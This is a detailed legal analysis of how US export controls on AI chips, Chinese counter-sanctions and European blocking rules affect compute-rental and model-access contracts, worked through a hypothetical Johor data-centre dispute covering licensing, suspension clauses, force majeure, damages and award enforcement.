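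Casares-Lauritsen argues in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* that civil liability is most likely when a company does more than foreign law clearly requires and has assets, operations or staff that China can reach. This seems a sensible guide to the cases so far, but doing only what foreign law requires is not a defence, because Article 12 makes no exception for companies that foreign law compels to act. Defence24's *Expert commentary on the judgment of the Shanghai Maritime Court* cautions, though, that the article's ban on taking account of foreign sanctions does not cover all of them, because a court has to decide whether the particular measure is discriminatory.

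An earlier case shows how assets in China can give a claimant leverage. A Chinese contractor came under US sanctions after finishing work on an oil-production vessel for a European company, which then withheld payment. Solicitors Journal's *China's counter-sanctions regime reshapes lender risk* (2026) reports that the Nanjing Maritime Court accepted the contractor's claim even though the contract provided for arbitration. The court froze the vessel, and the parties settled through mediation in 2024. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) puts the settlement at RMB 99.7 million.

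Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes two larger claims that Chinese courts had yet to decide. Haiyue Energy sued the Chinese subsidiaries of JPMorgan and Citi (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan, Citi Sued for Frozen Payments to Sanctioned China Firm*, 2026) over about $40 million that never reached an oil seller in Hong Kong. Haiyue was not under US sanctions, so a win would extend protection to companies harmed by sanctions on their trading partners. The Chinese chip company Wingtech sought about $1.2 billion from its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia and senior executives for complying with measures by Dutch authorities.

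### The first blocking order

The Ministry of Commerce issued its first order under the 2021 rules on 2 May 2026, more than five years after introducing them. The order forbade anyone to recognise, enforce or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of dealing in Iranian oil, according to Xinhua's *MOFCOM Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. Iran-Related Oil Sanctions* (2026).

A Chinese bank that closed a refinery's account because of the sanctions could therefore face a fine and a lawsuit. If it kept the account open, it could come under US sanctions itself. According to CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), ending a transaction that sanctions have made impossible in practice would not normally violate the order, but refusing one that could still go ahead might.

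Shortly before the order, China's financial regulator privately told banks to pause new yuan loans to the refineries but not to call in existing ones, according to *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners*, a Bloomberg report carried in The Standard. The regulator apparently wanted to limit the banks' exposure to American sanctions even as a ministry was preparing to forbid compliance with them.

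China first used Decree No. 835 on 15 May, against the European Union. The European Commission was investigating whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received unfair subsidies, and had reportedly demanded information from Chinese banks. The Chinese ministries declared the demands improper and forbade anyone in China to help with the investigation. The decree was then 32 days old, so China can identify a foreign measure quickly when it wants to.

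### China's response to the remote access rule

The day after BIS announced the remote access rule, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce objected and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists". The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the ministry also called for consultation. The Foreign Ministry described the US measures as "long-arm jurisdiction" and interference in China's normal trade with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chip*. The Foreign Ministry's wording closely resembles the test in the 2021 blocking rules.

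By early December, however, China had apparently neither identified the rule as improper nor issued an order against it. A threat of countermeasures does not prohibit the provider from complying. On 3 December, the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), was still advising data centres to meet BIS's February licensing deadline.

China may be holding back a Ministry of Commerce order while it negotiates with the United States, since their tariff truce is due to expire in January. Such an order would remove the provider's argument that the parent cannot sue under the 2021 rules, so the provider should check again whether the ministry has issued one before refusing the customer's chips in January.

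### European and British blocking rules

The EU and the UK also have blocking rules, but these cover only the foreign laws on a published list. The EU Blocking Statute dates from 1996, and its annex lists American measures on Cuba and Iran. The EU added more Iran measures in 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions. The UK kept its own version after Brexit. Neither list includes the American export controls on chips, so a cloud company in Frankfurt or London could turn away a Chinese customer because of the remote access rule without violating the blocking rules.

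The leading case is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). In November 2018, days after US sanctions on the Iranian bank returned, Telekom cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of its Hamburg branch. Telekom gave no reason, but its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice held that the EU blocking statute, which bars EU companies from complying with certain US sanctions, could apply even though no US authority had ordered Telekom to act.

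A company can generally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it is obeying a listed American law, it has to prove that it had another reason. The Court of Justice said the German courts could undo Telekom's termination unless doing so would affect the company disproportionately. The courts could consider that Telekom had not asked the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions.

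Blocking rules are less useful when a transaction depends on a company they don't cover. In Beneathco, a British broker refused to pay an oil trader that was under US sanctions, and the judge thought the UK's blocking rule would not have changed the result. Even if the UK forbids a British broker to obey American sanctions, it cannot make a bank in New York process a transfer.

### What the provider risks

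Suppose the provider has to decide in January 2027 whether to switch on the last 31 chips, and China has still issued no order. Its main risks are:

| State | If it supplies without a BIS licence | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fines, prosecution for wilful breaches, and loss of chip supplies | No apparent penalty |
| China | No apparent penalty | A damages claim, and penalties if China later issues an order |
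| Singapore | No apparent ban on the rental, but misleading a supplier could be fraud | Damages in the arbitration, under English law |
| Malaysia | No apparent ban on the rental, but trade controls apply if the chips leave the country | No apparent penalty |

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia appears to have a blocking rule against American export controls.

The location of the provider's assets and staff determines how serious these risks are. If everything it owns is in Singapore and Johor, a Chinese court would have little to seize. BIS could do more damage because the provider needs new chips, repairs and software updates from companies that follow American rules. AnJie Broad warns that an operator that keeps serving Chinese companies without a required licence could be added to the Entity List. This provider would be wise to refuse the 31 chips.

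The choice would be harder if the provider also owned a $50 million data centre in Shanghai with 40 employees. A Chinese court could freeze the property during a lawsuit. If the provider disobeyed a prohibition order, officials could restrict its data transfers and stop its managers from leaving the country. It would still need American chips, so it would face a serious penalty whichever state it obeyed. An executive who signed the refusal in Singapore might be reluctant to visit Shanghai.

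The provider can limit its exposure by refusing only what American law forbids. Withholding the 31 chips that need a licence would cost the customer about $777,000 a year, while switching off all 364 would cost about $9.1 million. Most of the larger loss would come from chips that need no licence, so the provider would find it much harder to argue that American law required the shutdown.

The ownership checks that BIS expects can also conflict with Chinese law. Another State Council measure from spring 2026, Decree No. 834, restricts supply-chain investigations in China that violate Chinese law. Jones Day thinks the main target is malicious collection of sensitive information, such as gathering evidence for foreign sanctions. Asking the customer for its ownership chart should therefore be fairly safe, while sending investigators to interview the parent's suppliers in Shenzhen would be riskier.

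### Licences and exemptions

A BIS licence would solve the problem most completely, because the provider could supply all 364 chips without breaking American law or giving the customer's parent a reason to sue. An American authorisation seems to have helped in the Nanjing case. Minval, an Azerbaijani outlet summarising a Foreign Policy article, reports that the European company settled after obtaining an exemption from US sanctions. But BIS can refuse a licence, or grant one too late to prevent a breach of contract.

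Applying for an export licence can be worthwhile even if BIS is likely to refuse it. Squire Patton Boggs advise that an application for an American sanctions licence can serve as evidence in a Chinese court that a company tried to perform its contract. The same reasoning should apply to export licences. Applying would also strengthen any foreign-illegality defence under English law.

China offers exemptions too, but mainly to its own companies. Under the 2021 rules, a Chinese company can ask the Ministry of Commerce for permission to comply with a blocked foreign measure, and the ministry must decide within 30 days of accepting the application. If it agrees, people harmed by the company's compliance cannot sue for damages under those rules. Decree No. 835 lets Chinese citizens and organisations make a similar request to the Ministry of Justice, but sets no deadline for a decision.

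Neither provision expressly lets a Singapore company apply. If the provider had a subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai, the subsidiary could ask for permission to stop serving a customer, but that permission might not cover its Singapore parent. The EU's exemption lets companies based in the EU ask the European Commission for permission to obey a listed law if disobeying it would seriously damage their interests.

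## Writing a contract that survives a change in the rules

The provider in Johor may owe damages because it promised 64 extra chips and the contract left open what would happen if some of them needed a licence. The parties can agree in advance who bears the loss when the rules change, but no clause can make an unlicensed supply lawful or bind BIS.

### Making the licence a condition

The signed option is unconditional, so the provider probably breaks the contract if it withholds the last 31 chips in January 2027. If the three years began in June 2026, 29 months would remain, and the customer's claim, at about $777,000 a year, would be nearly $1.9 million.

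Suppose the parties had instead agreed that the provider must supply extra chips only once it holds every export licence it needs. The provider must apply within ten working days of the customer's notice. If it has no licence after 180 days, either side can cancel the affected chips, and the customer owes nothing for them.

In January the provider would switch on 33 chips and apply for a licence for the other 31. It would not be in breach, because its obligation to supply those 31 would not yet have begun. If BIS refused, the customer would have to rent 31 chips elsewhere and bear the extra cost. A customer that accepts this risk might reasonably ask for a lower price.

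The condition also gives the provider a reason to hope that BIS refuses, because the provider could then rent the same chips to someone else at nearly twice the price. The customer therefore needs the contract to require the provider to apply, and to let the customer see the application and BIS's replies. The customer should also make sure that the provider cannot rely on a licence requirement that the provider caused. For example, if BIS adds tenants' chips together, and the provider rents 40 B200s to another Chinese-owned company in December, the provider will be over the threshold before it supplies any of the 64.

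A licence application needs information from both parties. Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* recommends that equipment leases specify who must give exporters the information and commitments they need. If the customer won't disclose its owners, the provider's deadline for applying should pause.

The wording can be a problem too, since a Chinese-owned customer may be unable to acknowledge that American law applies to it. The contract can refer to "any export authorisation the provider needs", which requires no such acknowledgement, but this would not protect the provider from a claim in China.

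### Promises about ownership and use

Providers usually ask customers to guarantee in the contract who owns them, who will use the chips and for what, and to report any changes. The provider needs these facts to count its restricted-country compute and to answer questions from chip manufacturers. An honest customer may still object because its investors expect confidentiality or because it can't know what each of its users does. It could offer to guarantee only what it knows after reasonable checks, and to ask its users the same questions.

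Such promises often fail because they are vague. For example, the customer in the running example could truthfully sign a statement that it is "not incorporated in China". The provider should instead copy the headquarters test in the American rule. A broader test would reduce sales. When Anthropic excluded majority Chinese-owned companies in 2025, an executive told the Financial Times that the change could reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

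Morgan Lewis warns that recent enforcement actions show standard clauses and self-certification cannot outweigh other signs of a violation. If a tenant claims to be Japanese but its engineers all log in from Shenzhen, the provider cannot rely on the tenant's certificate to satisfy regulators. The provider could claim damages for the false promise, but it would recover only what the tenant, or a parent that guaranteed the contract, can pay.

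Audit rights let the provider check who is using the 300 chips, for example by asking for login records and a list of the companies using them. The customer will worry about exposing its model weights and training data, so it could insist on an independent auditor who reports only who the users are and how many chips they use. For model access, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their identity and use.

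An audit has limited use if a confidentiality clause stops the provider from showing the results to BIS or a manufacturer. An audit can also leave the provider worse off, because learning that a restricted-country company is behind an account can trigger a licence requirement. The provider therefore also needs a right to suspend the service.

### What standard terms let providers do

Most model-access customers accept the provider's standard terms. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026), from the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, surveys 20 standard contracts for chat-based AI services from 13 providers, including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral. It covers consumer and business terms for customers in the UK and Europe.

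*Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, summarises findings on how contracts handle government restrictions. Export-control clauses are often vague and make the customer promise to comply, although the provider also has to make compliance possible. Some providers can change their list of supported countries during the contract. Many can terminate for convenience and suspend the service when the law requires it. Providers' terms often treat a government order as an excuse for not supplying the service, but usually still require the customer to pay.

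SCL's *Chat Ts&Cs* (2026) notes that Christopher Millard, who leads the Queen Mary project, is also Senior Counsel at Bristows, so the firm knows the study well but is not independent of it. Marks & Clerk's *Understanding AI provider terms before deployment* adds that most limits on providers' liability are tiny. The survey covers chat services, so it provides little evidence about large chip rentals, where the parties are more likely to negotiate.

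Anthropic's terms, for example, let it suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service or that providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and restore access, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A customer challenging a suspension for illegality would have to show that Anthropic's belief was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that it was wrong.

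OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement also allowed suspension when the law required it. Fees were non-refundable, and customers could not cancel a minimum spending commitment except where the law or the agreement allowed. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks online terms, reports in *OpenAI business terms* that a new version took effect on 1 January 2026 and kept these features.

### Nineteen days without a model

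Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Suppose a customer had committed to pay $1.2 million a year, spread evenly, for a model it lost for the same period:

$1,200,000 × 19 ÷ 365 = $62,466, or about $62,500.

How much of this the customer gets back depends on the contract:

| Clause | What the customer gets back |
|---|---|
| Payment continues during a lawful suspension | Nothing |
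| Fees stop during the suspension | $62,466 |
| Customer may leave after ten days, with a refund from the start of the outage | $600,000, if it prepaid the year and the outage began halfway through |

The third customer gains less than $600,000, because it still has to buy six months of model access from someone else. The second clause is worth less if it has a waiting period. If fees stop only after the tenth day, the customer saves nine days' fees, or $29,589.

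Terms.Law's *The AI vendor shutdown problem*, by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov, recommends a compromise for suspensions that the law requires. The customer would get no service credits, but the suspension would count towards the customer's right to terminate, and fees would stop if it lasted long enough.

What a customer loses also depends on how it pays. Under Anthropic's standard terms, customers pay the fees their accounts incur, so a customer that pays only for what it uses would owe nothing for 19 days without service. A customer with an annual commitment might catch up by using more later in the year, but it may lose the balance if it can't. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), prepaid credits ordinarily expire after a year, with no refund unless the law requires one. A provider might be more willing to extend the deadline by 19 days than to return money, and an extension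 would be enough for many customers.

None of these clauses entitles the customer to compensation for lost business. If a retailer's AI sales assistant stopped working and the retailer lost $400,000 in profit, Anthropic's terms would exclude claims for the lost profit and for the cost of buying a replacement. A company that resells AI features faces a further risk if it has promised its own clients continuous service. Tokmakov advises such companies to give their clients the same suspension terms that they accept from their provider.

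### Force majeure and RTI v MUR

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. The clause in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement expressly included government action but did not excuse payment. Anthropic's one-sentence clause covers circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control and makes no exception for payment. If a bank blocked an Anthropic customer's payment, the customer could at least argue that the clause excused the delay.

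Providers want government orders on the list of force majeure events so that a forced shutdown is not a breach. Customers can accept this if they also get a right to terminate. Bristows suggests that customers with enough bargaining power exclude regulatory changes from force majeure, and require the provider to give notice, try to overcome the disruption and resume the service quickly.

Force majeure clauses often apply only if the affected party could not have overcome the problem by "reasonable endeavours". In *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the UK Supreme Court decided whether this requires a party to accept something different from what the contract promised. MUR had agreed in 2016 to ship bauxite for RTI from Guinea to Ukraine each month, for payment in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned RTI's parent company, making delays to dollar payments highly likely. MUR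 stopped shipping and relied on force majeure.

RTI offered to pay in euros, which MUR's bank could convert into dollars, and to cover any loss. MUR refused. The arbitrators awarded RTI damages, and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed that MUR could have overcome the problem at no cost to itself. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that reasonable endeavours are steps towards performing the contract as written, and the contract gave MUR a right to dollars. The court would not take away a valuable right unless the contract clearly said so. It also thought that asking whether a substitute was just as good would make commercial contracts less predictable.

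The same problem could arise in Johor. Suppose a US bank blocks the customer's rent payment, and the customer offers to pay in Singapore dollars and cover all conversion costs. If the contract has a clause like MUR's, the provider could refuse the money and suspend access to the chips, even if the offer would leave it no worse off. Reasonable endeavours also would not require the provider to supply chips in Texas when it had promised them in Johor.

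Parties who want more flexibility have to write it into the contract as a duty. The Supreme Court relied on an earlier case about strikes in Vancouver, in which a ship's charterers could have avoided a delay by using an option in their contract but did not have to. A clause saying the provider "may" accept another currency therefore would not help the customer. It should say the provider "must" accept another currency if dollar payments fail.

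### Change in law and substitute service

Force majeure covers events that prevent performance, but a new rule may only make performance more expensive. If BIS let the provider continue on condition that it paid $200,000 a year for outside audits, the provider could still perform. A change-in-law clause can settle who pays the added cost. The provider will argue that it set its price under the old rules, and the customer will argue that the provider understands the chip business better and can spread the cost over all its tenants.

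Conventus Law describes clauses that let parties terminate, suspend or modify a contract if a new rule makes performance unlawful or commercially impracticable. These clauses can fail if the parties disagree about what counts as a change in the rules. In November 2026 BIS said that some chip rentals had needed a licence since 2023. A provider would call that a change, but its customer could argue that BIS had only explained an old rule. The clause should therefore cover new official interpretations and letters to individual companies, as well as new laws.

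The clause also needs to specify what happens if the parties can't agree, because English courts generally do not enforce a bare promise to negotiate. For example, the provider could suspend access to the affected chips after 30 days, and either party could cancel that part of the contract after 90 days.

A substitute-service clause may keep a contract in force when a model is withdrawn. Tokmakov recommends defining a service by what it does, instead of naming a model. If a provider promises Fable 5 and the government withdraws it, the provider may owe nothing else. If the provider promises text generation of a stated quality, it has to find another model that meets the standard. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June 2026, so some of its customers had an obvious fallback.

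Bristows suggests lower fees when the fallback is weaker. With a 40 percent discount, the customer paying $1.2 million a year would get back $24,986 for the 19 days and could keep working. The contract still needs to set a minimum standard for the fallback, or the provider could offer a much older model.

For the last 31 chips in the running example, the provider could offer B200s in a US data centre, which the remote access rule does not cover. However, the customer may not want its data in the United States, and its Chinese parent may need permission to send a model there.

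### Refunds and the right to leave

The customer in Johor pays $7,884,000 in advance each year if the parties keep the first-year arrangement. It will want any unused part back if the service stops, whoever is to blame, but the provider may already have spent the money on servers and cooling. Quarterly payments of $1,971,000 would reduce the amount at risk for both.

Refund clauses often have the wrong trigger. If the customer is owed a refund only on termination, the provider can suspend the service for months and keep the advance payment. A version of OpenAI's terms for US government buyers adds a pro rata refund if OpenAI discontinues a service, but a temporary suspension might not count as discontinuation. If the provider becomes insolvent, the customer may recover little unless a bank has guaranteed the refund.

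A right to terminate after a fixed number of days solves the first problem. Without one, leaving can be expensive. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment became due immediately on termination, unless the customer terminated for cause. A legally required suspension would probably not be a breach by OpenAI, so a customer who terminated halfway through the year might have owed $600,000 for a service it could not use.

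Providers need protection from termination too. A three-year chip contract should not end because BIS takes two weeks to answer a question. A broad right to terminate can also let a party escape a bad price. If the provider could end the whole contract because 31 extra chips needed a licence, it could earn about $7.5 million a year more from the original 300 chips. The parties should limit termination to the affected chips, unless the customer can't use the rest without them.

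When the service ends, the customer also has to get its data out, including model weights that may be on servers it can no longer reach. Tokmakov recommends that the customer's right to export data survive suspension and termination, and that the provider help with the move at an agreed rate. A chip rental contract could give the customer 14 days' access to storage, with no further computing, where the law allows.

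### When either company is sold

An assignment clause controls whether a party can transfer the contract to someone else. A change-of-control clause applies when the party stays the same but its owner changes. Export rules make the second clause especially important, because a new owner can immediately turn a customer into a restricted-country company. If a Chinese group bought a Korean firm that was renting 400 B200s in Johor, the data centre would then be supplying 14,400,000 TPP to such a company.

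An ordinary ban on assignment might not cover that sale, because the Korean firm would still be the customer. Mayer Brown reports that many compute contracts deal with this by treating a change of control as an assignment that needs consent. The clause should require notice before the sale closes, since the provider may need a licence by then. Mayer Brown also warns that moving remote or physical access to chips outside the United States may need American authorisation, in which case the provider's consent is not enough.

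Customers fear that the provider will use its right to refuse consent to a sale to demand a higher price. A clause that bars the provider from unreasonably withholding consent gives them grounds to object. The provider should then make clear that it can reasonably refuse if the sale would create a licence requirement. A sale could also help. In the running example, if a Japanese company bought the customer from its Chinese parent and no restricted-country company used the chips, none of the chips would count towards the threshold.

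Some contracts make the customer's whole remaining commitment payable if it changes hands without consent. With two years left on the Johor commitment, that would be $15,768,000. If the clause treats the sale as a breach, an English tribunal could find it to be an unenforceable penalty, but only if the sum is out of all proportion to the provider's legitimate interest.

### Hedging the price of replacement compute

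Under the conditional option, the customer is left with no chips and no claim if BIS refuses a licence. The customer could reduce its exposure to rising rents by buying compute futures, but the CFTC is still reviewing CME Group's contracts. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported in late October that the regulator had received more than 100 responses to its request for views.

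In the meantime, traders have other choices, including the futures on the Cypriot-supervised venue. Kalshi, a US prediction exchange also regulated by the CFTC, already offered a similar product in August. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* that Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, questioned why his company's contracts needed such a long review.

One CME contract would cover a B200 for a month, so the customer could hedge its 31 missing chips with 31 contracts for each month. Suppose it buys them at $5.86 an hour and the market price rises to $6.86:

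31 contracts × 730 hours × $1 = $22,630 a month.

This would pay for the rise in the cost of replacement chips. It would not recover the difference between $5.86 and the $3 in the original contract, because the market price was already $5.86 when the customer bought the futures.

Cash settlement avoids the delivery problem because nobody has to supply any chips. The remote access rule covers chips and their use, so paying a price difference does not in itself need a BIS licence, although sanctions can still forbid dealing with a particular trader. If the seller in a forward promises actual compute at a fixed price on a later date, the seller has to be able to deliver it lawfully. The same applies to the option in the running example, which works much like such a forward.

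Removing delivery from the contract makes it more likely to be regulated as a derivative. American law generally exempts forwards from its rules on futures and swaps if the parties intend physical delivery. A private contract that only pays the difference between an agreed price of $3 and the market price would probably be a swap, and usually only larger or professional parties can trade swaps off an exchange. In the UK, a firm that deals in derivatives without the authorisation it needs generally cannot enforce the contract, and the other party can recover what it paid. Two companies that write their own hedge to escape export controls could therefore have a contract that one of them cannot enforce.

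A lawful hedge can still fail if it tracks the wrong price. Suppose Chinese-owned tenants leave Johor because of the remote access rule and rent chips in the United States. Chip rents might then fall in Johor and rise in the United States. A Johor operator that had sold futures on American rents to protect itself against falling prices would lose money on both its chips and its futures.

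## Getting a remedy and collecting it in another country

A provider of compute or model access can cut off service in seconds, and the customer cannot make up the lost time, because a B200 that sits idle on Monday cannot do two days' work on Tuesday. The customer also has little property it can hold during the dispute, since the servers are in the provider's building and often contain the customer's data.

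This favours whichever side already has the money, which in the running example is the provider during the first year. If the customer had agreed to pay in arrears, the provider would have to claim payment for chip-hours it could not take back.

### Getting the service switched back on

The usual remedy in English contract law is damages rather than an order to perform. Arbitrators would probably refuse to order the provider in Johor to supply 64 B200s if the customer could rent them elsewhere. The customer would have a better case if no other operator had 64 chips free. Even then, the arbitrators would be more likely to order the provider to apply for any licence it needs than to order it to supply the chips without one.

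A full arbitration can easily take a year, but some arbitration rules, including those of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, let a party ask for an emergency arbitrator, who can decide urgent requests within days. Courts in Singapore and Malaysia can enforce an emergency arbitrator's orders. The customer should ask for something modest, such as access to copy its model weights or a ban on renting the 64 chips to anyone else for a few weeks.

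The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company soon afterwards. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite holding fully paid licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction and, as S&P Global reported, accused Microsoft of acting only on its own interpretation of the EU sanctions.

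The court gave Microsoft formal notice of the case on 28 July. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* explains that Nayara withdrew its petition two days later because Microsoft had restored the services. Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025) adds that the judge left Nayara free to return to court.

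The judge therefore never decided whether Microsoft had broken its contract or whether EU sanctions excused it. The lawsuit may have persuaded Microsoft to restore the services, but Nayara also had about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, which few customers could match. Microsoft could also restore the services without taking anything from another customer, whereas a data centre that had already rented out the 64 B200s would have to remove the new tenant or find more chips.

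### Calculating the loss

Suppose the customer exercises its option in January 2027 and the provider refuses to supply any of the 64 chips. A similar long reservation elsewhere now costs $4 an hour. That is less than October's index price of $5.86, but $1 more than the contract price:

64 chips × 8,760 hours × $1 = $560,640 a year.

With 29 months left on the contract, the total is $1,354,880, before any reduction for the customer receiving the money early. The provider needs no licence for 33 of the chips, so it has no obvious defence to $698,610 of this. Its foreign-illegality defence to the other $656,270 would probably fail under English law.

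The customer has to take reasonable steps to limit its loss. If it finds 64 chips at $3.60, it can claim only 60 cents an hour. If it could have rented them at $4 in January but waited until the price reached $5, the provider would not normally have to pay the extra $1 an hour.

Later events can also reduce the award. In *The Golden Victory* (2007), a shipping company returned a chartered vessel four years early. The Iraq war then began, which would have let the company cancel the charter anyway, so the House of Lords limited the owner's damages to the period before the war. If Malaysia banned the supply of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in January 2028, the arbitrators would probably not compensate the customer for losses after that date.

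A customer that has to delay a new model may lose much more than the price difference. It can recover lost profits if the parties could reasonably have foreseen that kind of loss when they signed, unless the contract excludes such claims.

If the customer abandons the original 300 chips, the provider's loss depends on the rate at which it can rent them to someone else. At $4 an hour, it earns more than under the original contract. At $2, it loses $2,628,000 a year. If finding a new tenant takes a month, it also loses $657,000 in rent that it cannot earn later. A take-or-pay clause may help, because the provider can then claim the agreed price as a debt, and a creditor generally has no duty to limit its loss.

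### Court judgments and arbitral awards

The winner of a case can collect from assets in another country only if the courts there recognise the decision. For arbitral awards, more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958. Their courts must enforce a foreign award without re-examining the merits, unless one of the convention's exceptions applies. The loser can object, for example, that it had no proper notice of the case, that the arbitrators were not appointed as the parties had agreed, or that a court at the seat of the arbitration has set the award aside.

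No treaty on court judgments has as many members as the New York Convention on arbitral awards. The Hague Convention of 2005 covers judgments from a court that the parties chose as the only one to hear their disputes. The broader Hague Convention of 2019 also covers non-exclusive court clauses and many cases with no clause at all, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Hague 2019 judgments convention comes into force in UK* (2025) explains. By March 2026, according to Conflict of Laws' *HCCH Monthly Update* (2026), 38 states and the EU had joined the 2005 convention. The 2019 convention had 33 parties, most of them the EU and its members, and few outside Europe.

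| | New York Convention (awards) | Hague 2005 (exclusive court clauses) | Hague 2019 (wider range of judgments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| China | Yes | Signed, not ratified | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes, since July 2025 |
| European Union | All member states | Yes | Yes, except Denmark |

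The companies in Johor would have found it harder to collect if they had chosen the English courts. Singapore would enforce an English judgment under the 2005 convention, and Malaysia would do so under a 1958 statute that lists the United Kingdom. China has no such treaty with the UK, but its courts can enforce a foreign judgment if they find that the other country would enforce theirs. The Shanghai Maritime Court enforced an English judgment on that basis in 2022. Because the companies chose arbitration, they can rely on the New York Convention in both Malaysia and China, and Singapore's own arbitration law covers an award made in Singapore.

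Neither Hague convention requires countries to enforce interim orders. No treaty would therefore require a court in Johor to enforce an interim English injunction ordering the provider to keep the chips running.

### When enforcing an award offends public policy

Under Article V(2)(b) of the New York Convention, a court may refuse to enforce an award if enforcement would violate its own country's public policy. The provider might use this exception if the customer won damages and tried to collect them from an account in New York. It would argue that the award punishes it for obeying an American export rule.

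American courts interpret the exception narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore v RAKTA* (1974), an American company had abandoned a paper-mill project in Egypt around the time of the 1967 war with Israel. It argued that American foreign policy had required it to leave, but a federal appeals court enforced the award against it. The court said it could refuse enforcement under the exception only if enforcement would violate the country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". The provider has a stronger argument because it was obeying a binding rule, not just foreign policy. But it could pay damages without giving anyone an unlicensed chip, so an American court might well enforce the award.

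English judges drew a similar distinction in a 2026 sanctions case, *OWH v RTI*. OWH was a German bank owned almost entirely by VTB, a sanctioned Russian bank. It had currency contracts with RTI, the Jersey company that had offered to pay for its bauxite shipments in euros. RTI's parent, Rusal, guaranteed the contracts. When the rouble fell in February 2022, OWH demanded $43.5 million in extra security. RTI refused because it feared the money would reach VTB. OWH ended the contracts, and London arbitrators held RTI and Rusal liable for about €214 million.

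Rusal asked the High Court not to enforce the award, relying on a Jersey law that protects people from civil claims if they withheld payment because they reasonably believed sanctions required it. Hill Dickinson's *Court upholds order for enforcement of LCIA arbitration award in sanctions-related dispute* (2026) reports that the court accepted this protection as an important part of the sanctions system but still enforced the award. The Jersey law gave RTI a possible defence but did not forbid it to pay, and paying the award would not break English or Jersey sanctions. Rusal had also failed to raise the point with the arbitrators. The provider in Johor should therefore present its licence argument during the arbitration, even if it expects to lose.

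The EU gives its companies much stronger protection against Russian claimants. Article 11 of its main Russia sanctions regulation forbids anyone to satisfy a Russian party's claim over a contract that the sanctions have affected. The text published by Better Regulation expressly includes claims under bonds and guarantees. If a company in Moscow had paid €2 million in advance for the use of chips in Frankfurt and EU sanctions then forbade the supply, it might be unable to recover the money in Germany even though it had received no compute.

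German courts have applied the ban to refunds of this kind. Buse's *Enforcement of Arbitral Awards and Ordre Public* describes a case in which a Stuttgart court refused to enforce a Russian award because an arbitrator had not disclosed his appointment in related disputes and because Article 11 barred payment of the claim, including the return of advance payments. Another case concerns a contract between the Belgian company Reibel and a Russian buyer. Noerr's *ECJ's Advocate General affirms the arbitrability of disputes relating to sanctions* (2026) reports a non-binding opinion by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice that arbitrators may hear these claims, but that the ban on paying is part of EU public policy. He also said that courts must check awards for compliance even if neither party asks, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Advocate General Bondi's Opinion in Case C/802-24*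 (2026).

A company that keeps an advance payment may still face a claim in another country, even if it wins an arbitration over the refund. Global Sanctions' *Russian court rejects EU sanctions defence in damages claim* (2026) describes how the Russian company Port Lavna paid EU suppliers €8.8 million for coal-handling equipment. After the EU banned supplying it in 2022, the suppliers neither finished the work nor returned the money. Port Lavna lost an arbitration over the refund, then sued in Russia, where the court rejected the suppliers' sanctions defence.

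These EU rules do not help a company that obeys American chip controls. If a Frankfurt data centre refused to rent B200s to a Chinese-owned customer to comply with the remote access rule, Article 11 would not stop the customer's claim, because no EU sanction affected the contract.

### Collecting from the provider in Johor

Suppose the arbitrators award the customer the full $1,354,880. The customer may be able to collect without going to court, because it still owes rent on the original 300 chips. If the second year's rent of $7,884,000 is not yet due, the customer could deduct the award and pay $6,529,120. It should check the contract first, because many providers forbid deductions from rent. If this one does, it could treat the shortfall as a breach and switch off all 300 chips.

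If the customer cannot deduct the award, it should start in Singapore, where the provider has its headquarters and probably its main bank account. The High Court there can give permission to enforce the award like a judgment. The customer could then take money from the account, or ask the court to make the provider's other tenants pay their rent to the customer. The provider has three months to ask the same court to set the award aside, but a mistake of law by the arbitrators is not a sufficient reason to do so.

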